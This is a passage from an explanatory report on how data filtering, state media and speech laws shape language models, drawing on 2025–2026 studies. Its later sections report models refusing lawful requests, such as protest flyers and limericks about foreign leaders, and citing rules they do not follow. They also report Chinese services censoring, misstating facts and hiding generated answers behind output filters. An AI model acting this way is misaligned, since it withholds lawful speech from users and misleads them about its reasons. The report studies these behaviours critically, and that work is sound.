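The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of weapons-related biology, but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant science, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression,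 but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

A filtered model could still answer a question when given a passage that contained the answer. The tests were multiple-choice, and the models were small and had not been trained as chatbots.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from a corpus while trying to keep biology. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would have needed 1/30 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model, and 1/7,000 to match the token-filtered model. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Filtering also did some damage in biology, which is closely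 related to medicine, but they found none in more distant subjects.

A token-level legality filter could in theory delete an unlawful slogan from a newspaper report and keep the rest. That would avoid many of the wrongful removals in the worked example. But the model would then be trained on an account of a prosecution without the words that led to it, and that account would not help it learn whether the words were quoted or endorsed.

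Rathi and Radford found that label errors weakened the filter considerably, but that a developer could still filter effectively by lowering the threshold and training a larger model. More aggressive filters, however, made models worse at everything. A developer trying to satisfy a strict law with a poor classifier would therefore also weaken the model on subjects the law doesn't forbid.

The effects of filtering do not always last. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that they could be reversed fairly easily, though it studied models trained on proteins rather than human language. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information may not be the only reason the models in *Deep Ignorance* relearned the filtered material so slowly.

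A legality filter may also be less durable than the biology result suggests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that anyone trying to restore dangerous knowledge would struggle to find good data, noting that their test materials cost more than $200,000 to create. Banned political writing is usually much easier to obtain, because it is often on sale in a neighboring country.

### Why removing bad behaviour is harder

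Filtering has worked less well when it targeted a behavior. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on C4, a web corpus that its makers had cleaned with the Shutterstock list and other filters. They then added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in steps up to 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so any change came from the added text.

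Training on more 4chan data made the models more toxic without correction, but also better at recognising toxicity and easier to correct. The researchers found the pattern of activity inside each model associated with toxic text, and steered the model away from that pattern as it generated text. After this correction, models trained on some 4chan data, up to a certain amount, were less toxic than models trained on none.

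A smaller experiment suggests why. A model represents each feature of its input, such as toxicity, as a direction in a space of many dimensions. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as the largest value of |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>| over all other features *j*, where each *v* is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the feature is separate from all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as at least one of them. In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 features, features with little training data were the most entangled, and adding data separated them. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with those for anger or slang, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity will affect them too.

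Maini and colleagues also concluded that deletion isn't enough. They rewrote harmful pages to explain the harm, and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. One source page was a plain archive entry for a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota in 1920. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains how wrong lynching was. The full set of measures reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both Maini's and Li's groups found that filtered models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

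O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation that fits both sets of results. Knowledge, such as how to grow a particular virus, is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them cannot work it out. A propensity, or tendency to behave in some way, needs no precise information, so a model can learn to be rude or to comply with bad requests from bits of text all over the corpus. They present this as speculation, and the experiments behind it differ in subject, size and method.

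Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical content could still learn to refuse medical questions. Those trained with medical words hidden refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models did. They think this is because medicine has its own vocabulary, so the model only needs to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to isolate because it uses ordinary words in a nasty way. The filtered models were also poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. By analogy, a developer who filtered out both blasphemy and insults to monarchs might later struggle to teach the model to refuse one and allow the other.

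*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how well an AI model behaves. It similarly found that removing such text did little more to improve behavior once the researchers had added positive examples. A state that wants models to share its outlook may have more success adding text that expresses it, including state media, than filtering out dissent.

### What happens to an unlawful opinion?

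Whether a model expresses an opinion depends partly on what it has learned and partly on its tendency to express it. The page arguing that the king of Thailand has too much money and power contains facts, such as the size of the royal fortune and the names of people in prison for criticising him. It also contains the argument that inherited power is hard to justify, which a model could learn from a pamphlet against Louis XVI or a British newspaper column. Whether the model will write such an argument about this king depends heavily on post-training.

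If the hypothesis is right, a filter for Article 112 would remove facts about the Thai monarchy but leave most of the model's ability to attack it. A user could still get a fluent attack built from general arguments against kings, but it would lack the details that would make it informative or let a reader check it. That would be a poor result even by the standards of the law's supporters, because the model could still insult the monarchy, and users everywhere would lose lawful information about Thailand.

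The likely effect of a filter varies with the law. A false accusation against a named person may appear on only a few pages, so a filter might remove it completely. Holocaust denial relies on specific false claims about documents and buildings, which a filter might keep a model from learning, but also on a general habit of dismissing evidence, which the model could learn from other conspiracy theories. Blasphemy laws often punish mockery, and a model that has learned to mock one religion could probably mock a legally protected one even if the filter had removed all examples of that.

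The filter could have a stronger effect than this suggests, for two reasons. First, missing knowledge could indirectly change the model's opinion: a model trained without text about the prosecutions might describe the monarchy more warmly because it lacks unfavorable information. Second, the distinction assumes that similar arguments remain elsewhere in the corpus. If a developer removed criticism of every monarch and every government, the model would have fewer such arguments to learn from.

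These experiments filtered for dangerous biology, medicine, toxicity, general harm and text about AI, but not for legality. No one appears to have published an experiment that trained matched models on corpora filtered under different countries' laws. Such a study could train models with the same architecture on three versions of one corpus, one filtered for Thai law, one for German law and one unfiltered. It would also need a version with the same number of pages removed at random, to separate the effect of the law from the effect of having less text. The researchers would then ask each model about royal finances and past prosecutions, and ask it for a satirical poem about the Thai king. If the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance* is right, the model trained on the corpus filtered for Thai law should do worse on the questions but write the poem about as readily as the others.

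## Does one state's speech law reach models trained elsewhere?

A state's speech law can affect models trained elsewhere by changing the web before anyone crawls it. For decades, some states have controlled what people publish, and developers around the world train on the resulting web. A speech law can also bind a developer whose finished model people then use in countries where the law has no force. Most of the evidence on both effects concerns China, which controls speech strictly and whose companies make the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

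### State media in the training data

The Chinese state scripts some speech as well as forbidding some. Its Publicity Department has newspapers print certain articles almost word for word. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre on China, this scripted material made up 6.1% of Communist Party newspapers in 2012 and 7.8% in 2022, and passed 50% on some politically sensitive days.

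Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies to trace such text from the web to chatbots' answers (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Nature, May 2026). They started with the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. They checked each document for five-word sequences that also appeared in scripted news articles or in articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Party study app. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) overlapped enough to count as matches (see the companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*). Among documents that mentioned the Party's plenary meetings, 24% matched.

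Matches were about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio may overstate the imbalance in a finished corpus, because developers often add Wikipedia separately. Matches can also come from unofficial sites. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text. A developer who blocked the addresses of state media would therefore miss some of this text.

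Commercial developers might have removed this text from their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had been trained on it. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. In 3–10% of cases, the models completed the second half almost exactly, which was at least as often as they did for phrases from general Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but a model that can complete a slogan won't necessarily repeat it when a user asks about politics.

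Only one of the six studies changed a model's training and measured the effect. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose original corpus contained little or no Chinese state media, and continued its pretraining on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web text. They then asked each version questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a version without the extra pretraining. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference.

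All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to China. Scripted news had the largest effect and general web text the smallest, so training on more Chinese text explains only part of the change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

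The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but it probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary training. The researchers urge caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, because recently added documents influence a model more. The experiment gave Llama 2 the scripted articles last and all together, whereas only about one in 60 Chinese documents in CulturaX matches state media.

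### The same question in two languages

Outside researchers can't retrain commercial models, so Waight's group wrote 828 questions about countries, leaders and institutions and compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. Human annotators rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, while the result for questions about other countries was close to chance. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a report for Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) writes that when AI models acted as judges, they picked the Chinese answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

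A further audit used questions that people had put to ChatGPT, to check whether the researchers' own wording had produced the gap. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the results for 822 political questions. The Chinese answer was more favourable nearly 75% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% of the time for GPT-4o.

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so most text in that language probably comes from people living under that country's media rules. Across 6,051 prompts, models tended to describe governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was the more favourable one 75% of the time for countries with the worst press freedom, compared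 with 54% for those with good press freedom.

All of these audits are correlational, because the researchers varied the language of the questions and not the models' training. Countries with a controlled press may also have less text online in their languages, and developers may do less post-training in those languages. People writing freely in their own language might also judge their government less harshly than foreigners writing in English. The Llama experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but doesn't establish how much of the pattern state media explains.

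Chatbots that search the web can also draw on state media in their answers. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The tools repeated false pro-China claims in response to 33% of typical prompts in Mandarin and 24% in English, a gap they attribute to differences in the sources and systems the tools rely on. A developer could reduce this influence by changing the search results, without retraining the model.

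Because companies have retired most of the models in the original audits, the researchers repeated the work on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a panel of AI judges. *Model Audit* reports that every model still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and that the relationship with press freedom held. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models completed state-media phrases more often than the older ones, but the researchers gave the newer models an extra instruction to continue the text without comment, which makes results from the two groups harder to compare.

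In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament and a university teacher, asked a compressed model from the American company NVIDIA whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Ko asked in Chinese and changed only the script, using Simplified characters, as in mainland China, or Traditional characters, as in Taiwan. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in Simplified and 0.06 in Traditional. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced no such gap. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters.

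The web is a likely source of this difference, but perhaps not the only one. NVIDIA's documentation lists post-training data that the company generated with Chinese companies' models. Restrictions that Chinese law placed on those companies could have reached the American model that way, although Ko could not tell whether the data had any effect.

### When the law binds the developer

DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the newer models in Waight's audits, had only a small gap between languages because its English answers were also strongly favourable to China. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". The researchers ranked it the most pro-China model in both languages. English web text alone seems unlikely to have produced these answers, so the developer's choices probably contributed.

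Pan and Xu looked for the effects of such choices in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, February 2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They drew the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 2.8%.

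Pan and Xu argue that training data alone can't explain this gap. If the censored Chinese web were the whole cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused much less and the gap with the American models narrowed. General caution or weaker technology would have affected those questions too.

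ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was also the only one released before China's 2023 measures on generative AI took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower rate. Pan and Xu say their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Their argument is also consistent with a filtered corpus. A developer who removed sensitive pages in both languages could produce a model that did badly on sensitive questions in both and well on ordinary ones. Refusals more likely come from post-training, but the wrong answers are harder to explain. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.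 Its training data may have contained too little about him, or post-training may have taught it to avoid the subject. Even if text was missing, we can't tell from the answer whether the developer filtered it out or Chinese websites never published it.

There is some direct evidence that officials have changed what a developer collects. Pan and Xu quote a 2025 report in which China's internet regulator says BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict web-crawling rules during an enforcement campaign. The BaiChuan model in their study dates from 2023, so the new rules can't explain its refusals.

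### What the service adds to the model

A Chinese chatbot's restrictions may be in its weights or in the software around it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the software in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. In March 2025 they put 80 potentially sensitive questions to five services in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated each question five times in each language. They examined the data passing between each service and the user's browser to find where the service had blocked an answer.

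| Service | Company | Queries blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | During the answer |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | During the answer |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | During the answer |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | Before the answer |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | Before the answer |

Blocks on questions were very consistent, but blocks on answers varied between attempts. In one case, a user asked Qwen who leads China, and the service sent the browser an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a content warning instead. The model had produced the information, and an output filter had withheld it. However, Ablove and colleagues had web search switched on, so some withheld answers may have relied on search results rather than on what the model had learned.

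The study doesn't show what proportion of the censorship happens outside the model, because the researchers didn't count refusals that the model had learned in training. Doubao may have declined many questions that its filters let through. But the blocks show that several companies still relied heavily on external filters. Ablove and colleagues think this is because developers can't exclude all objectionable content from such large corpora and post-training isn't reliable enough to meet a strict legal duty.

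The researchers found that these filters blocked much the same content when they tried the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The companies could have limited the filters to users in China, as Facebook did when it blocked the group that discussed the king only for users in Thailand. Someone who downloads an open-weight version and runs it on another computer avoids the filters, but the model still has whatever it learned in training.

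### Chinese models run abroad

Model weights seem to carry some restrictions. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with political activities, varying only whether the place was China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models, including open-weight ones, were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government peacefully. General caution wouldn't explain why refusals depended on the country. However, the researchers could not tell whether regulation, training data or another choice by the developer had caused the pattern.

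*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar evidence from a 2025 study of DeepSeek's R1 model. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 avoided politically charged questions in more than one language, and that models trained to imitate it did too. A company that never used DeepSeek's service could therefore inherit these restrictions by using a smaller model based on R1.

Restrictions can also affect answers about other countries. A researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories for *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. On the ten most affected topics, material about China replaced much or all of the answer in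 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin responses. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was an exception, at about 14% in both languages.

These results describe what users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, might have seen in April 2026. They don't show how the models' weights would behave on their own, because OpenRouter passes requests to different hosts, which may add instructions or run modified versions of the models. The researcher also ran each question only once per model and language, and used Claude to score the answers.

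A Chinese model can stay closer to the official line in English than in Chinese. China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes a question about foreign public opinion that Qwen answered more openly in Chinese and Danish than in English. English-speaking users therefore can't assume the restrictions are meant only for a Chinese audience.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove its political positions. Ko also tested a version of Qwen that other developers had modified to stop it from refusing. It answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown that the original had refused, but still used Beijing's official names for the events. It also still affirmed, in English and both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

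A four-sentence instruction at the start of the conversation was enough to bring the modified Qwen close to Taiwan's position. A company abroad that notices a bias can therefore correct it with little effort, at least on a narrow subject like this one. But Pan and Xu warn that companies building on Chinese models could spread censorship without realising it. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that these models are gaining users worldwide, partly because they cost less than American ones.

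### How much of this comes from filtering?

Waight and colleagues provide good evidence that training data can carry a state's norms into a model whose developer isn't under that state's authority. But they didn't test a legality filter. The Chinese state had shaped the text before any developer collected it, and the Llama experiment added state media without removing criticism. They also measured how favourably models described a government, not whether the models followed its laws.

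Adding state media to a corpus and removing criticism from it can have different effects. Suppose that 100 documents discuss a Chinese political meeting, of which 24 repeat state media, 10 criticise the Party and 66 do neither. A filter that removed all 10 critical documents would raise the share of state media only from 24% to about 27%. The Llama experiment suggests what happens when the share of state media grows, but not how a model would change if its training data lost all criticism of the Party.

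The restrictions that researchers have located most clearly in Chinese models are in later training or output filters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which DeepSeek's written reasoning contained sensitive material that its final answer left out or reworded. If the model could produce that material without a search, any filter on its training data had not removed it completely. Chinese developers may still have removed a great deal, since the national standard requires them to, but nobody has published a comparison of Chinese models trained with and without such a filter.

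Outside China, a legality filter would do little to limit the influence of Chinese state media. American law generally allows people to publish and read state media articles, so a developer in California could remove every page that is illegal there and still train on text scripted by China's Publicity Department. To remove that text, the developer would need a separate policy on propaganda and software that could recognise copies of the articles on other websites.

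## Which country's law do models apply by default?

A model's answers can show which country's rules it describes when nobody names a country, and whether it refuses to write text that only some countries punish. The two results may match different countries' laws. For example, a model may describe the First Amendment when asked in English about free speech, but still refuse to write a flyer against the king of Thailand.

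### The language of the question

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 prompts, all short phrases such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", with no names of countries, statutes or agencies. They gave each prompt to four American and three Chinese models in both languages, once with no instruction, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. One bilingual annotator labelled each of the 2,520 answers by the country whose rules it mainly described, without seeing which model had written it. A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first 83% of the time.

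Without instructions, models often avoided choosing a country. American models answered 29% of the English prompts with American rules alone, and most of the others with general principles or by comparing several countries. Chinese models compared countries in 61% of their English answers. When the models had to give one answer, they mostly used American rules for English prompts and Chinese rules for Chinese prompts. The table groups these single answers by the developer's country.

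| Models | Prompt language | American rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | No single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | English | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 8.3% |
| American | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 40.4% |
| Chinese | English | 81.1% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% | 1.1% | 47.2% |

The prompt's language predicted the answer far better than the developer's country did. Chinese models used American rules for English prompts even more often than American models did. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B never answered an English prompt with Chinese rules alone, whatever instruction it was given. The developer's country mattered more when models had no instruction. Chinese models then answered 62% of the Chinese prompts with Chinese rules, compared with 43% for American models.

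Wang and Suresh suggest that English text about taxes or unions mostly concerns American institutions, that Chinese text mostly concerns mainland ones, and that post-training may reinforce the American default. Their study can't separate these causes. The Chinese prompts also contained more clues about the country. They were in Simplified characters, which people use mainly in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia, and at least one used the mainland term for an administrative appeal. China is a reasonable guess from such a prompt, and a stronger one than the United States is from an English prompt, since English is an official language in dozens of countries.

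A wrong guess about which country's law applies can matter a great deal to someone who lives in one country and writes in the language of another. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese may get a fluent account of rules that don't apply. Wang and Suresh cite a report that Canadian accountants were correcting AI tax advice based on American rules. An answer fails one of the criteria in *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for answers to information-seeking questions, if it presents American law as the default when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless it makes clear that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules.

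### The pull of large countries

Testing only two languages can't show what happens when 20 countries share a language, as with Spanish. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages with 44 questions about facts that vary by place, such as the legal drinking age, the emergency phone number and the length of parental leave.

To measure any tendency towards American answers, they calculated

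*B*<sub>US</sub> = *P*<sub>obs</sub> − *P*<sub>exp</sub>

where *P*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of replies that included the American answer, and *P*<sub>exp</sub> is how often that answer is correct in the countries where people speak the language. The subtraction matters because countries often share an answer. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may simply be right. Across the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, against an expected 26%, so the average *B*<sub>US</sub> was 0.24. It ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

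Models replaced the local answer entirely with the American one in 6.5% of replies. For example, one model answered a French question about when "the constitution" was signed with the date of the American constitution. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. In another 8.7%, several answers were valid for the language and the model preferred the one that matched the United States.

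The counting method may also explain why Wang and Suresh found almost no American answers to Chinese prompts. They would have labelled a reply that listed several countries as a comparison, while Mor-Lan and colleagues would have counted it as including the American answer.

In every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested, models gave the American answer more often after post-training to follow instructions than after pretraining alone. They also gave more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (*r* = 0.95). These models seem to have learned to offer several countries' answers, including the American one. A developer can therefore change whose rules a model presents without changing the pretraining corpus.

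Within a language, models favoured countries with more speakers. In Spanish, they over-represented Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. Population explained only about 41% of the variation between countries.

The evidence about law in particular is thinner. The study's "Law" category showed little American bias (0.05), but it contains only three questions, on jaywalking, paid holidays and pepper spray. The American answers to these are often correct in other countries too. Other legal questions, including those on the drinking age and parental leave, are in a broader category about the state, where the bias was 0.30.

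Naming the country in the prompt makes clear which country's law is meant, but models still sometimes give the American answer. Among the more accurate models, those that made fewer mistakes tended to give the American answer in a larger share of them.

### Who will a model criticise?

A model that describes the wrong country's tax rules makes a factual mistake that the user can check, but one that refuses to write something because of another country's speech law leaves the user without the text. In March 2026, the Oversight Board looked for such refusals in ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

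The study compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, the researchers picked four targets: a named leader, a public office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. For every target, they asked the models for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, and two texts that satirised or justified violence. They sent each request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, and received 13,524 responses. They counted a flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral as a refusal.

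The gap in refusal rates between restrictive countries (34%) and permissive ones (14%) appeared only for the flyers and limericks. Models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all the requests that involved violence. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusing a flyer or limerick were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1, partly because the study covered only ten places.

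The models differed so much that few were close to the average. The table shows eight of the ten models' refusal rates for flyers and limericks. The model the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4 is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Developer | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
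| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of requests regardless of the target country. Claude Opus 4 refused many requests even about permissive countries, with rates of 47.5% for Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 82.5% for Taiwan. The overall refusal rate for requests about Taiwan was higher than for one of the five restrictive countries.

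Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer against King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia and four of the five against King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. Its reasoning mentioned criminal penalties and lèse-majesté in almost all its responses about the two monarchs. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five flyers against Xi Jinping, and one refusal included a warning that such material could be "sensitive or illegal in certain jurisdictions, including China". DeepSeek-V3 gave Saudi law as one reason for refusing a flyer against the Saudi government.

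In other refusals, the model cited a rule that it didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write four of five flyers against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan. In one refusal, it said it could not target the leader of any country, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III.

### Did the models know where the user was?

The Oversight Board concludes that some models apply restrictive speech laws outside the countries that have them. Its example is demonstrators in Brisbane who want flyers about events in China or Saudi Arabia. But its researchers didn't test that request, because their prompt for a flyer began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the country being criticised. A flyer against the Thai king was therefore for a protest in Thailand, where Article 112 applies and anyone who handed it out could go to prison. Nothing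 in the prompt mentioned Australia, and a model normally receives only the text of a request.

The flyer results are good evidence that several models treat requests about restrictive countries differently, but weaker evidence that a model would apply Thai law to someone it knew to be in Australia. The refusals may still be a mistake, because a demonstrator in Bangkok may understand the risk and choose to take it. The limerick prompt avoids much of the problem of location, because it named a target but didn't say where anyone would publish the poem. Most models refused limericks less often than flyers. A direct test would request the same flyer for a rally in Bangkok and for one outside the Thai consulate in Brisbane, then compare the responses.

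The Board says that models may be practising "censorship by proxy", in which users lose lawful speech because a company's model reflects another state's restrictions. The study doesn't show that companies are acting on those states' behalf, though the phrase could suggest it. Suzor, a Board member who helped to lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

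In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) argues that the findings deserve serious attention but calls their cause an unresolved "black-box issue". Calvert also reports a 45% refusal rate for China.

Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* is more sceptical about the Board's position. It describes the report as part of an attempt to gain influence beyond Meta, which funds the Board, and notes that the Board has no formal way to change the policies of the companies whose models it tested. The Board says Meta had no role in the research. The results also don't look like favouritism towards Meta, since its Llama 4 Maverick had one of the clearest gaps between the two groups of countries.

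The companies have said very little in public. The Associated Press contacted several of them when the study appeared and received no immediate reply (Tang, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, 2026). A month later, Osmonbekov reported that Meta had declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not responded.

### Why did the models refuse?

Although the Board couldn't determine the cause, its results make some explanations more likely than others.

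Models may have written some neutral flyers, which counted as refusals, because their training data contained little criticism of the ruler. That is a poor explanation for refusals about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, since people have published a great deal of criticism of both in English. State media in the training data is also less likely to be the main cause, because the prompts were in English. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive countries. Google probably trained both models on similar text, so the difference more likely arose in later training.

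Output filters might also explain the refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts refusals into error messages, canned replies and refusals that the model generates itself. The first two are more likely to indicate a filter outside the model. With the cloud services' optional filters off, the Board received no error codes for blocked content, and many of the refusals discussed the leader or country in the request. A hidden filter could still have affected some closed models, but it is unlikely to explain the refusals from Llama and DeepSeek, which have open weights and which the Board used through Google's cloud service.

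Caution learned in post-training fits more of the evidence. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, which are less likely to lead to arrests. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive countries. Llama 4 Maverick said none of the restrictive governments deserved support, usually citing human rights, but it also often said there were no good reasons to protest against them. That looks more like caution about the consequences of protest than sympathy with the governments.

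Such caution can sound legal even when no law is involved. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in longer conversations, includes an exchange about common criticisms of political leaders in general, in which the model refused to help with "illegal or harmful activities, including criticisms of political leaders", although nobody had mentioned a country. A refusal that calls a request illegal is therefore weak evidence that the model was applying a particular statute.

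Caution is also hard to distinguish from censorship, according to *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025), because a model can use the same words to protect a user from harm and to suppress a political subject. If a model refuses to write a flyer that could send its author to prison, it could be doing either or both.

### How learning about a law can cause a refusal

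A model may also refuse because it recalls a specific law and reasons from it. Gemini 3 Pro's responses about the Thai and Cambodian kings are the best evidence for this. But models don't seem to apply every speech law they have learned. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both wrote all five flyers against Erdogan, even though Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president. Perhaps text about the Thai monarchy mentions lèse-majesté so often that models closely associate the two, while text about Erdogan covers many other things.

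Knowledge of a law and caution from post-training could easily work together. A model learns from news reports that people go to prison for mocking a king, and it learns in post-training to refuse requests that seem illegal or dangerous. According to the Board, all six developers also tell users in their terms not to break local laws, though nobody has shown that these terms affected the models' training.

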